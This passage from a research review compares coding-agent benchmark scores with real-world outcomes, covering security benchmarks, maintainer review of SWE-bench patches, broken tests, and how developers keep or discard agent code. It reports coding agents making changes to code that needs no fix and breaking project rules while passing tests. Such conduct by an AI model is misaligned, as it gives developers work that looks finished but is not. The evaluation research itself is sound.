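Zhao and colleagues collected over 20,000 changes that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source software and turned 186 of them into tasks. For each task, they took the version before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature, and had an agent rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the flaw. Wu and colleagues built their 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. For most of them, they favored large fixes in large projects to make the tasks harder. The six models they tested produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was also secure for only 25.1%.

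In the invented example of 1,000 requests, this selection can more than double the model's measured flaw rate. Suppose human developers make mistakes exactly as often as the model does, on 40% of the 100 risky requests and 5% of the other 900. They leave 85 flaws, 40 in risky features and 45 in ordinary ones. If a researcher turns those 85 features into a benchmark, risky tasks make up 47% of it, compared with 10% of the original requests. The model will write flawed code for about 18 of the 85 tasks, or 21%, compared with 8.5% of all 1,000 requests.

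Even though the human developers are no more error-prone than the model, they would have a flaw rate of 100% on this benchmark because the researcher picked only features that they got wrong. Zhao and colleagues selected tasks for their real benchmark in the same way, keeping a task only if the original human code failed the security tests. Their results show that agents often fail where people once failed, but not whether agents or people write more secure code in general.

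The 21% also assumes that, within each group, the model's mistakes are unrelated to the humans'. If the model tends to make mistakes on the same features, its rate on the benchmark will be higher. Memorization is one cause. Security experts who examined failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw.

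Using tasks chosen to expose serious flaws is practical because such flaws are rare enough in ordinary work that a random sample of requests would contain few opportunities to make them. A targeted test shows more efficiently which defenses a model omits, though it can't by itself show how often the flaws occur in daily use.

### Requests that need no change

Tests of whether code works can miss a different problem, which is an agent changing code that needs no fix. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from merged fixes, so each contains a bug that still needs fixing, and an agent that always changes the code is never wrong to do so. In a live project, someone may have already fixed the bug. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite an estimate that duplicates can account for up to 49% of bug reports.

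Researchers took 200 tasks from a benchmark, applied the correct fix to each, and gave agents the original bug report. The agents should have left the program unchanged, though they could still edit tests and documentation. Even with the fix visible as the latest entry in the project's history, the five models tested made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

The instructions had a large effect on how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone. It did so in 60.5% of cases when given only the bug report, 36.5% when told to edit the code, and 47.5% when told to reproduce the bug before addressing it. When the prompt also allowed it to stop if there was nothing to fix, the rate rose to 88.5%. On the ordinary version of the benchmark, where the bug is still present, the same four prompts gave success rates between 60.8% and 69.0%. From those scores alone, a developer would have little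 idea that one prompt led to needless edits in about one case in nine and another in almost two out of three.

The most cautious prompt also made the model more likely to leave partly fixed bugs alone. The researchers created 150 cases in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 77.3% of these cases with the plain bug report, and in 93.6% with permission to stop. Which prompt is better for a project depends on how many of its open reports describe bugs that are already gone and how many describe bugs that are only partly fixed. A benchmark in which no one has tried to fix any of the bugs can't show which prompt is better.

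*RealSWE* has the same limitation, because its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Its prompts resemble real requests, but each is still for a change that a project wanted.

### Comparing models with fixed prompts

The usual defense of fixed prompts is that they make models comparable. If every model gets the same prompts and the same tests, differences in the requests can't explain a gap between their scores. Repository studies lack this advantage, because developers may choose one tool for small repairs and another for large features. An evaluation with unrealistic prompts could still identify the better model, as long as realistic prompts would rank the models in the same order.

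The ranking of models on working code mostly held when Kim and colleagues switched to realistic prompts, with only two of the 21 pairs among the seven models changing places. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had each led it by a point or less. The evidence for this change is modest. Averaged over three runs, MiMo V2.5 Pro gained 1.5 points on Qwen3.7 Plus. When the researchers counted a task as resolved only if at least two of the three runs succeeded, the gain was 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.3. They didn't adjust that interval for having singled out one pair among many. The larger gaps, such as the one between DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, remained with the realistic prompts.

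Security rankings look less stable. In Flood's prompting test of nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked eighth when the prompt didn't mention security. With "write secure code" added, they ranked first and second, while CodeLlama fell from second to sixth. The original scores were all within about seven points of each other, so small changes could reorder them. But a reminder can also widen a lead. In the main test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 6.7 points. With a one-sentence security reminder added, it led by 27.1 points.

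Researchers can compare models fairly without relying on a single prompt. Kim and colleagues gave every model both the original and the realistic version of each task, so they could compare models within each version and see which performed better on sparse requests. The prompt version can affect which model a buyer chooses. Qwen3.7 Plus scored one point higher than MiMo V2.5 Pro on the original prompts, but on the realistic ones it resolved slightly fewer tasks than MiMo and cost about 16 cents per task, compared with MiMo's 6.5 cents.

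## Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

A model's score on a coding benchmark depends on how its code is graded as well as on the prompts. SWE-bench and its successors grade a patch by running hidden tests, while an open-source project usually relies on a maintainer who reads the code. The results can differ because tests don't check many of the things maintainers look for, and because some tests pass incorrect behavior or fail correct behavior.

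### What hidden tests can't detect

A test runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected one. For the unsubscribe function, a test might add an address to the database, call the function, and check that the address is gone. A patch that passes could still use 200 lines where 10 would do. It could also break the page that exports the mailing list without failing any test, because regression tests only catch damage to behavior they cover.

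Passing patches often contain code they don't need. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Agents also write their own versions of functions that already exist. In tests by the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 recalled the relevant built-in function unprompted in 26 of 63 runs (41%), compared with 8% to 35% for earlier models. In eight runs, Fable 5.1 wrote its own replacement, which may pass the tests but gives the project more code to maintain.

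Many projects also have written rules for contributors. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collected 823 mandatory rules from the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and used a language model to write a small program to check each one. The rules vary by project. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask prohibits one.

The researchers then had four models, each in two scaffolds, prepare complete pull requests for 500 tasks. A scaffold is the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The researchers gave the agents a link to the project's rules and told them to read the rules, but the agents broke 43.1% of the applicable ones. Depending on the model and scaffold, 74.6% to 94.4% of patches passed the hidden tests, while agents followed 51.8% to 63.8% of the applicable rules. One Django patch passed the tests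 but checked a true-or-false value with `assertTrue`, although Django's guidelines require `assertIs`.

The 43.1% does not estimate how many patches a maintainer would refuse, because it gives an overlong commit title the same weight as a missing test. In runs that passed the hidden tests, about half of the violations occurred while the agent was working, such as committing without first running the tests, and might not be visible in the finished patch. The checking programs are also imperfect, as two engineers approved only 87.2% of a sample of 150. Many violations look easy to prevent, since putting the rules in a local file raised compliance by almost nine percentage points and barely changed the pass rate.

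### METR's maintainer review

A METR study published in March 2026 measured maintainers' refusals directly. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.

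The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. METR didn't tell them who or what had written it, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style. They accepted the patch or requested changes, explained any request for changes, and rated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR made the review more lenient by deleting leftover debugging files and asking maintainers not to penalize missing tests. In the main analysis, METR counted any patch that failed the hidden tests as not accepted.

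METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a refusal in this study doesn't always mean a patch is bad. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of their objections to these patches seem to have been small.

To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. The adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' test scores and their lower maintainer scores from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2 (standard error 2.7).

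Together, the two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average maintainer score of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary that maintainers would refuse "roughly half" rounds the adjusted result.

Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers accept good patches from agents and humans at the same rate and never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and across that range there would still be a gap, of about 16 to 29 points.

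Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't match the project's. They rejected others for breaking other code or not solving the issue, errors that better tests could have caught. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the issue. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate barely rose, but many more of its unsuccessful patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

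### Why the trend is uncertain

METR also asked whether maintainer scores were rising as fast as test scores. The last column of the table shows how many more points per year test scores gained than maintainer scores, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample | Average gap | Difference in yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
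| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is large in every row, but the trend is inconsistent. With all five models, maintainer scores appear to rise more slowly than test scores, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points when METR leaves out GPT-5, the only model in the sample that didn't lead the field at release, and it reverses in scikit-learn. With only five models, removing one can easily change the trend. The large gap for pytest is also hard to interpret because a single maintainer reviewed all of its patches and may just be strict.

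### The limits of the review, and newer models

METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of passing review. Each agent made one attempt without feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented some of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed fixes for old issues that their projects had already resolved, and they worked without the projects' usual automated style checks and tests. All the agents used the same scaffold, with models from mid-2024 to late 2025.

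Some evidence about newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and set the conditions for merging a solution to each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Grading combines tests, automated limits on the size of a change, and a language model's judgement of quality. A patch that fails any essential condition scores zero, and any other patch gets partial or full credit.

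In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program, and the maintainer had made it essential that all warning text go through this function. For longer warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, so a test of the output would pass, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line of those warnings.

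These scores aren't comparable with METR's. Cognition chose difficult tasks and keeps them private, and no maintainer reads each new patch. Cognition has also revised the benchmark since June. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a version that gives a score of zero to runs that took unfair help from the internet, and it mentions that version 2.0 is now out. However, the June results show that a model much newer than those in METR's study still fell well short of maintainers' conditions on hard tasks.

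### When the tests are wrong

Tests sometimes fail a correct patch, usually because they are too strict. These false failures lower a model's score. Tests can also pass a wrong or incomplete patch, usually because they check too little, and these false passes raise the score.

Strict tests are common in SWE-bench because developers usually wrote them to confirm one fix, not to accept every fix that would work. In the audit that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified, engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, but they didn't check the tasks that o3 solved consistently.

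One of these tasks is to change pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution with a different function name fails. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The agent receives a description of only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

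On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks too. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. If they had all been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check too little of the requested feature. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. In other cases, a model might guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. In an earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench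 Verified tasks that seemed almost impossible from the description alone.

Later research suggests that overly strict tests affect more of SWE-bench Verified than OpenAI's audit found. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to check whether each task's tests would reject some reasonable solution. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests.

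Next, the researchers had a model loosen the suspect test requirements in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested fix. This time, 61% passed. That doesn't prove they were correct, since looser tests also let some bad patches through. When the researchers made the same model loosen tests that seemed fine, 29% of failed patches passed. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points, to the median score among the 30 best submissions. The real correction is probably smaller because some of those patches may be wrong.

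The evidence of false passes is just as substantial. Aggarwal and Hu cite *SWE-ABS*, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the originally passing patches from the top 30 submissions. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, reports that experts judged 8 of 100 passing patches incomplete. The experts reviewed a patch only when two ratings of it differed by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale, so they may have missed other incomplete patches.

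False passes and false failures partly cancel out in a total score. By Aggarwal and Hu's figures, an average top-30 submission passes about 373 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Removing a fifth of those as false passes would lower its total by about 75 tasks, while correcting false failures would raise it by at most about 45. At that maximum, the total would fall by about 30 tasks, or 6 percentage points, even though about 120 individual results had changed.

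False failures also affect METR's result, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would refuse. As a check, maintainers reviewed 31 such patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, and the other audits suggest that false failures are more common. If so, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24.2 points. Aggarwal and Hu's generous estimate has a median of 9 points, and adding that to the maintainer score would still leave a gap of about 15 points.

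### What a pass rate supports

A pass rate is most useful for comparing models on the same tasks in the same scaffold. In Dang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 78.6% of the tasks in one scaffold and 86.6% in the other, so an eight-point difference between two models tested in different scaffolds could come entirely from the scaffolds.

Small differences in pass rate are weak evidence, even when the scaffold is the same, because they can depend on faults in the tests. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests changed the rank of 28 of the top 30 submissions, by up to ten places, and the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* changed the rank of all 30. A rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is too large to dismiss as a result of faulty tests. Models became much better at passing those tests, though memorized answers may account for part of the gain.

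Models may also rank differently on tests than with maintainers. METR estimated how long a task could take a human before each model's chance of success fell to 50%. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 when success meant passing the tests (39 minutes against 35), but behind when it meant satisfying the maintainers (2 minutes against 4). These estimates are rough, because few of the tasks are very short or very long, but they fit the maintainers' complaints about GPT-5's code quality.

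A model with a 60% pass rate on a benchmark may resolve a larger or smaller share of the issues in real projects. That share depends heavily on which issues someone counts. Opus 4.8's FrontierCode scores imply that it earned roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, compared with 13.4% on the hardest 50. Real issues can also lack the information or existing tests that benchmark tasks have, which would tend to lower the share resolved. Feedback could raise it, since many of the patches METR's maintainers rejected might have needed only another round of changes.

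## What developers discard, edit and keep

Developers change the mix of model-written code before committing it by discarding some outputs and editing those they keep. They also tell the model what is wrong and have it rewrite the code, repeating this until the result is acceptable or they give up.

Repeated prompting is easy to overlook because the committed code can be exactly what the model wrote. The model may have written it after the developer complained about three earlier versions, whereas SWE-bench and similar benchmarks grade the answer to a single prompt.

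### Suggestions in an editor

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 code completions that 1,141 developers had accepted in an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The extension saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second, so the researchers could compare later versions of the code with the original suggestion.

Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes of accepting them. By the end of the recorded period, most completions were either almost intact or gone. In 36% of cases, the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. Developers often seem to accept a suggestion to try it out, then decide a few minutes later whether to keep it.

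Selection therefore appears to matter more than editing here, but developers' edits were often substantial. A language model classified the saved versions by type of edit: 56% changed what the code does, 14% improved its quality, 10% adapted details such as names and values, and 9% removed the suggestion. These are shares of saved versions, so a suggestion reworked 50 times counts far more than one deleted at once. The researchers also dropped versions that no longer resembled the original suggestion, so the figures may omit some of the heaviest rewriting.

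Editing looks more common when researchers count every case with any edit. Liang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nam and colleagues of about 1,000 Google developers who used natural language to tell an assistant how to change their code. After accepting a change, the developers edited the code directly in 62% of cases and prompted the tool again in 12%. Even a single-character edit counts towards the 62%, so developers could have edited often while changing little of the code.

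### From agent session to commit

SWE-chat, the collection of recorded sessions that supplied the real requests for *RealSWE*, also shows what developers did with the agents' code. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users in 707 public repositories. The users had installed Entire, a tool that records their prompts, the agent's replies and every file change the agent makes. Entire stores these records in the repository and links them to the resulting commits.

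To trace the code, Baumann and colleagues replayed each agent's file changes in order. They labelled every line as agent-written or already there, and updated the labels after each change. Then they compared the agent's last version with the committed file. The table shows what happened to the agent-written lines, excluding sessions in which a person wrote all the committed code.

| What happened to agent-written code | All sessions in the table | Person and agent shared the work | Agent wrote nearly everything |
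|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent replaced it | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Person overwrote it | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Person deleted it | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

People deleted about 11 times as much agent-written code as they overwrote. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had returned elsewhere in a different form, and 92 had not reappeared in the commit at all. But deletion doesn't always mean the code was bad. For example, an agent may write a short script to reproduce a bug, and the developer has no reason to commit the script afterwards.

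The 59.4% figure is probably too high an estimate of how much agent-written code developers keep. The table excludes sessions in which developers threw away everything the agent wrote and then wrote the code themselves. The dataset also lacks abandoned sessions. If those produced a fifth of all agent-written code, the share that reached a commit would be 47.5%. The researchers could also match code to commits unambiguously in only 47.7% of the recorded sessions.

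The figure was much lower in the first release, in April 2026, when 44.3% of agent-written code reached a commit. Between the two releases, the number of repositories more than tripled, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%. Better agents, new users and different projects could each account for some of the rise. All the users are volunteers who publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, so the figure may not hold for companies with private code.

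### Asking again

Claude Code users in SWE-chat pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of their prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Together, pushback and interruptions affected 50.2% of all prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Pushback includes corrections, refusals and reports that something is broken. It also includes changes of mind, such as dropping a feature halfway through, so it doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. A language model labelled the prompts. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback, so "about half" is a rough figure.

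Longer conversations produce more usable code, according to Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. In June 2026, about a third of its users' one-turn conversations with cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. But only 59% of the pull requests from the longer conversations were merged, compared with 67% of those from one-turn conversations. If each conversation opened at most one pull request, about 22% of the one-turn conversations and at least 47% of the longer ones ended in a merge.

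That doesn't prove another prompt would have rescued a failed one-turn conversation. Some of those users may have wanted only an answer to a question, and people are more likely to continue when the agent is making progress.

Another round of prompting can also break code that was already correct. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked ChatGPT to add a method for setting default values, which it did. When the developer then asked for support for more data types, ChatGPT added the support but removed the method. A developer who checked only that the new data types worked would have missed the loss.

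### Security findings and who wrote the code

Baumann and colleagues also compared the security of commits according to who wrote them. They ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on each project before and after a commit, and looked only at the files the commit changed. They counted a finding as introduced if it appeared only after the commit, and as fixed if it appeared only before.

| Who wrote the committed code | Findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
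|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Person and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent (more than 99%) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The researchers call the last group "vibe coding", a popular term for leaving the programming to a model. These commits introduced almost four times as many findings per line as human-written commits. Code that people and a model wrote together was similar to human-written code, and slightly better after subtracting the findings that each group fixed (0.07 against 0.08).

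One explanation is that people who leave everything to an agent read less of its code. They keep more of it (65.0% against 55.9%), which is consistent with reading less, but the researchers point out that the agent's output might have suited those users better. Users also pushed back about as often in vibe coding sessions as in the others. That is weak evidence of careful reading, because complaints about a button's color and complaints about an unsafe database query both count as pushback.

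Developers may also give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves. One Semgrep rule produced 33% of all the findings. It flags GitHub Actions workflows, which build and test a project automatically, when they refer to outside code by a label that someone can later move to a different version. If developers are especially likely to leave workflow files to agents, vibe-coded commits will have more of these findings even if agents write the files no worse than people do.

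Developers may also differ in how much they delegate to agents. If beginners delegate more, part of the gap between evaluations and repository outcomes could come from their requests or their inability to recognise flaws. Experienced developers might instead delegate more because they know how to give instructions.

The researchers classified each session by who had written the committed lines, which depends on any editing before the commit. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines and the developer fixes a security flaw by rewriting three of them. The agent's share falls to 98.5%, so the session counts as shared work, but it would have counted as vibe coding if the developer had missed the flaw. Some of the gap could therefore exist because repairing a flaw by hand moves a session out of the vibe coding group.

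Vibe-coded commits also seem to be much smaller on average than the others. Across all commits, the rate of introduced findings was 0.13, barely above the human rate. If that average pools the three groups, vibe-coded commits can account for at most about 6% of the added lines, although 41% of sessions were vibe coding. If the larger commits include bulk additions such as imported libraries or generated data, those lines could lower the rate per line without making the rest of the code safer.

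Comparing the same developers doing similar tasks in different ways would rule out some of these explanations. The figures show that commits written almost entirely by agents contained more Semgrep findings per line, but not how many findings those developers would have introduced by writing the code themselves.

### What developers notice

Selection, editing and repeated prompting all depend on what a developer notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version of the unsubscribe function has a 40% chance of crashing and, independently, a 10% chance of allowing SQL injection. The developer runs the function and asks for a new version if it crashes, up to three versions in all. The chance that the final version crashes falls to 6.4%, but the chance that it allows SQL injection stays at 10% because the developer never tested for it.

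Developers' behavior gives some reason to expect this pattern. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them do security-related tasks with an agent. None of those who did the tasks mentioned security in their first prompt, even when they had just explained the relevant weakness in the interview. They also trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally. Some engineers had useful habits, such as asking the agent at the end whether any security problems remained, but these depended on individual initiative.

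Bappy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers frequently trusted insecure suggestions, such as hashing with the outdated MD5 method. Code that uses MD5 runs normally, so a quick trial does not reveal the weakness.

If developers mainly remove the faults they notice, code that won't run should be common among the problems they catch in conversation and rarer among those they fix after a commit. Tufano and colleagues collected problems of both kinds. They searched GitHub for commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for a problem, and confirmed 230 by hand. In ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub, they found 453 exchanges in which the user or the model pointed out a mistake in the code. They sorted these problems, along with others from 20 interviews, into 87 types.

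| Problem | Caught in conversation (453 exchanges) | Fixed after a commit (230 commits) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm or strategy | 54 (11.9%) | 7 (3.0%) |
| Build, syntax and similar errors | 130 (28.7%) | 58 (25.2%) |
| Missing edge cases | 25 (5.5%) | 13 (5.7%) |
| Weak error handling | 1 (0.2%) | 12 (5.2%) |
| Inefficient code | 0 | 9 (3.9%) |

Several rows fit the prediction. A wrong overall approach is usually obvious as soon as someone looks at the result, and it was four times as common in conversations as in later fixes. Weak error handling and inefficient code can go unnoticed until the program receives unusual input or a lot of data, and they appeared almost entirely in later fixes.

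Build errors are an exception. They include broken syntax and calls to functions that don't exist. These are among the easiest problems to detect, yet they were almost as common in later fixes as in conversations. One commit message in the study reads "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot". Some developers evidently commit code without running it.

The shares can be equal even if developers do filter out build errors, because both columns omit flaws that nobody finds. Suppose a model writes 1,000 build errors and 100 hidden flaws, and developers catch 90% of the build errors but only 10% of the hidden flaws before committing. Build errors make up 99% of what they caught, and the committed code still contains 100 build errors and 90 hidden flaws. If developers later find all the remaining build errors but only 10 more hidden flaws, build errors make up a similar share of the later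 fixes, 91%.

The two sources also differ in other ways. The conversations are all with ChatGPT, while the search for commits covered 17 tools. A conversation where the model repeats the same wrong approach five times can add five exchanges to the count. Developers may also be more willing to blame a tool for a silly syntax error than for a subtle one they approved after reading the code.

None of the taxonomy's eight main categories covers security. Developers may not have noticed security flaws, or may have fixed them without blaming an AI tool in the commit message. The taxonomy is therefore better evidence about visible mistakes than about the hidden security flaws that tests like Pearce and colleagues' are designed to find.

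### What acceptance rates leave out

Toolmakers have records of the suggestions that developers reject, which repository studies lack. Their usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. This rate depends partly on which suggestions the tool displays.

Cursor's completion tool, Tab, learns when to stay silent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the method. In training, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that a user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that a user rejects, and gets nothing for showing no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

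0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so for the same amount of use, developers accepted only about 1% more suggestions than before. Most of the improvement in the rate came with a fall in the number of suggestions they had to reject.

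Training that rewards a model when developers accept its code also affects the raw output, because the model learns to write what they accept. If developers accept an unsubscribe function that allows SQL injection as readily as a safe one, the reward does not steer the model toward the safe one.

A high acceptance rate can also come from small suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that developers accept and retain. With a new model, that count rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. These are relative changes, and without the starting levels they don't show what share of Copilot's suggestions developers keep. Rewarding length also led an early version of the model to write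 longer completions with too many comments.

Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate" for its agents. Heule and Katz define it in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals, but they publish no values. A low rate can show that users had to repair or replace the agent's work, which an acceptance rate would miss. Neither measure detects a flaw that nobody has noticed, so the insecure unsubscribe function would count as a complete success on both if it stayed in place for a year.

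Whether developers accept code depends on their own thresholds as well as on how well the code matches what they wanted. In a study that Cursor describes, junior developers were more likely to accept completions from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. In Jiang and colleagues' data, accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor, although the editor's version has no obvious connection to the quality of the code.

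A more direct way to measure developers' judgement is to show them code that is known to be wrong. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) tested students this way, mixing deliberately incorrect lines into the suggestions and recording who accepted them. The same method could estimate how often professional developers accept code with hidden security flaws and how often they accept sound code. These two rates determine how selection changes the flaw rate.

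Some developers no longer decide what to discard, edit or keep before the commit. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Their commits may contain agent output that nobody has read or edited.

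## How researchers identify AI-written code

A project's history records who committed each line, but not whether a model wrote it, so researchers look for other traces. These include comments that credit a tool, co-author lines, agent accounts, coding styles that a classifier recognises, and session logs. Developers leave different traces, so the method partly determines whose code a study includes.

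Researchers judge a detection method by its precision, the share of code it labels AI-written that really is, and its recall, the share of all AI-written code that it finds. They can estimate precision by checking a sample of labels by hand. Recall is much harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of the AI-written code in real projects.

### Comments that credit a tool

Mao and colleagues extended the comment search in Schreiber and Tippe's *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) from four tools to 11. They found 44,616 candidate files, many of them false matches, which they removed in several steps.

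The researchers first filtered files using rules. One rule required whole words, since GitHub's search also matches parts of words. Others looked for phrases such as "generated by" and checked that the surrounding text referred to code, not to an image or a piece of writing. A language model, ChatGPT 5-mini, then classified files that the rules couldn't, and people labelled those that were still uncertain. For each automated step, they checked samples of 100 kept and 100 rejected files.

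| Step | Files kept | Correct out of 100 kept | Correct out of 100 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 8,268 | 88 | 95 |
| Language model | 10,932 | 85 | 93 |
| Labelling by hand | 683 | – | – |

Removing duplicates left 19,816 files. The last column suggests that the filters discarded few AI-written files. If 5% to 7% of all the rejected files were AI-written, that would be about 1,200 to 1,700 files. The search probably missed far more AI-written code because that code had no such comment.

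The researchers then decided how much of a file each comment covered. A comment inside a function normally applies to that function. A comment between functions applies to the next one, unless it contains a word like "above" or "previous". These rules produced 42,792 functions and similar units, plus 9,843 whole files.

In another manual check, 87 of 100 functions (95% confidence interval about 79% to 92%) and 98 of 100 whole files were correctly labelled. The check confirmed that the comment described that code as AI-written, but couldn't show whether the comment was true or how much the developer had changed the code before committing it.

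This method misses anyone who doesn't write such a comment. Developers have little reason to credit a tool for completing half a line, and agents that identify themselves usually do so in the commit or pull request. ChatGPT is the most common tool in Mao and colleagues' sample, perhaps because developers find it natural to note the source when they copy code from a chat window. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used a larger search, collecting 35,361 comments from 12,962 repositories in Python and JavaScript alone, but it has the same limitation because it also depends on developers mentioning the tool in their code.

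### Choosing human code for comparison

Mao and colleagues took their human-written code from the same repositories, before the first known use of AI. A project's earliest code is often unfinished, so they used only stable periods. In a stable period, every version of the project was at least 80% of its final size, and the size varied by no more than 20% of that final size.

Each piece of human code had to be within 20% of the AI-written code's length, with more leeway for very short functions. If too few pieces qualified, the researchers took the closest in length.

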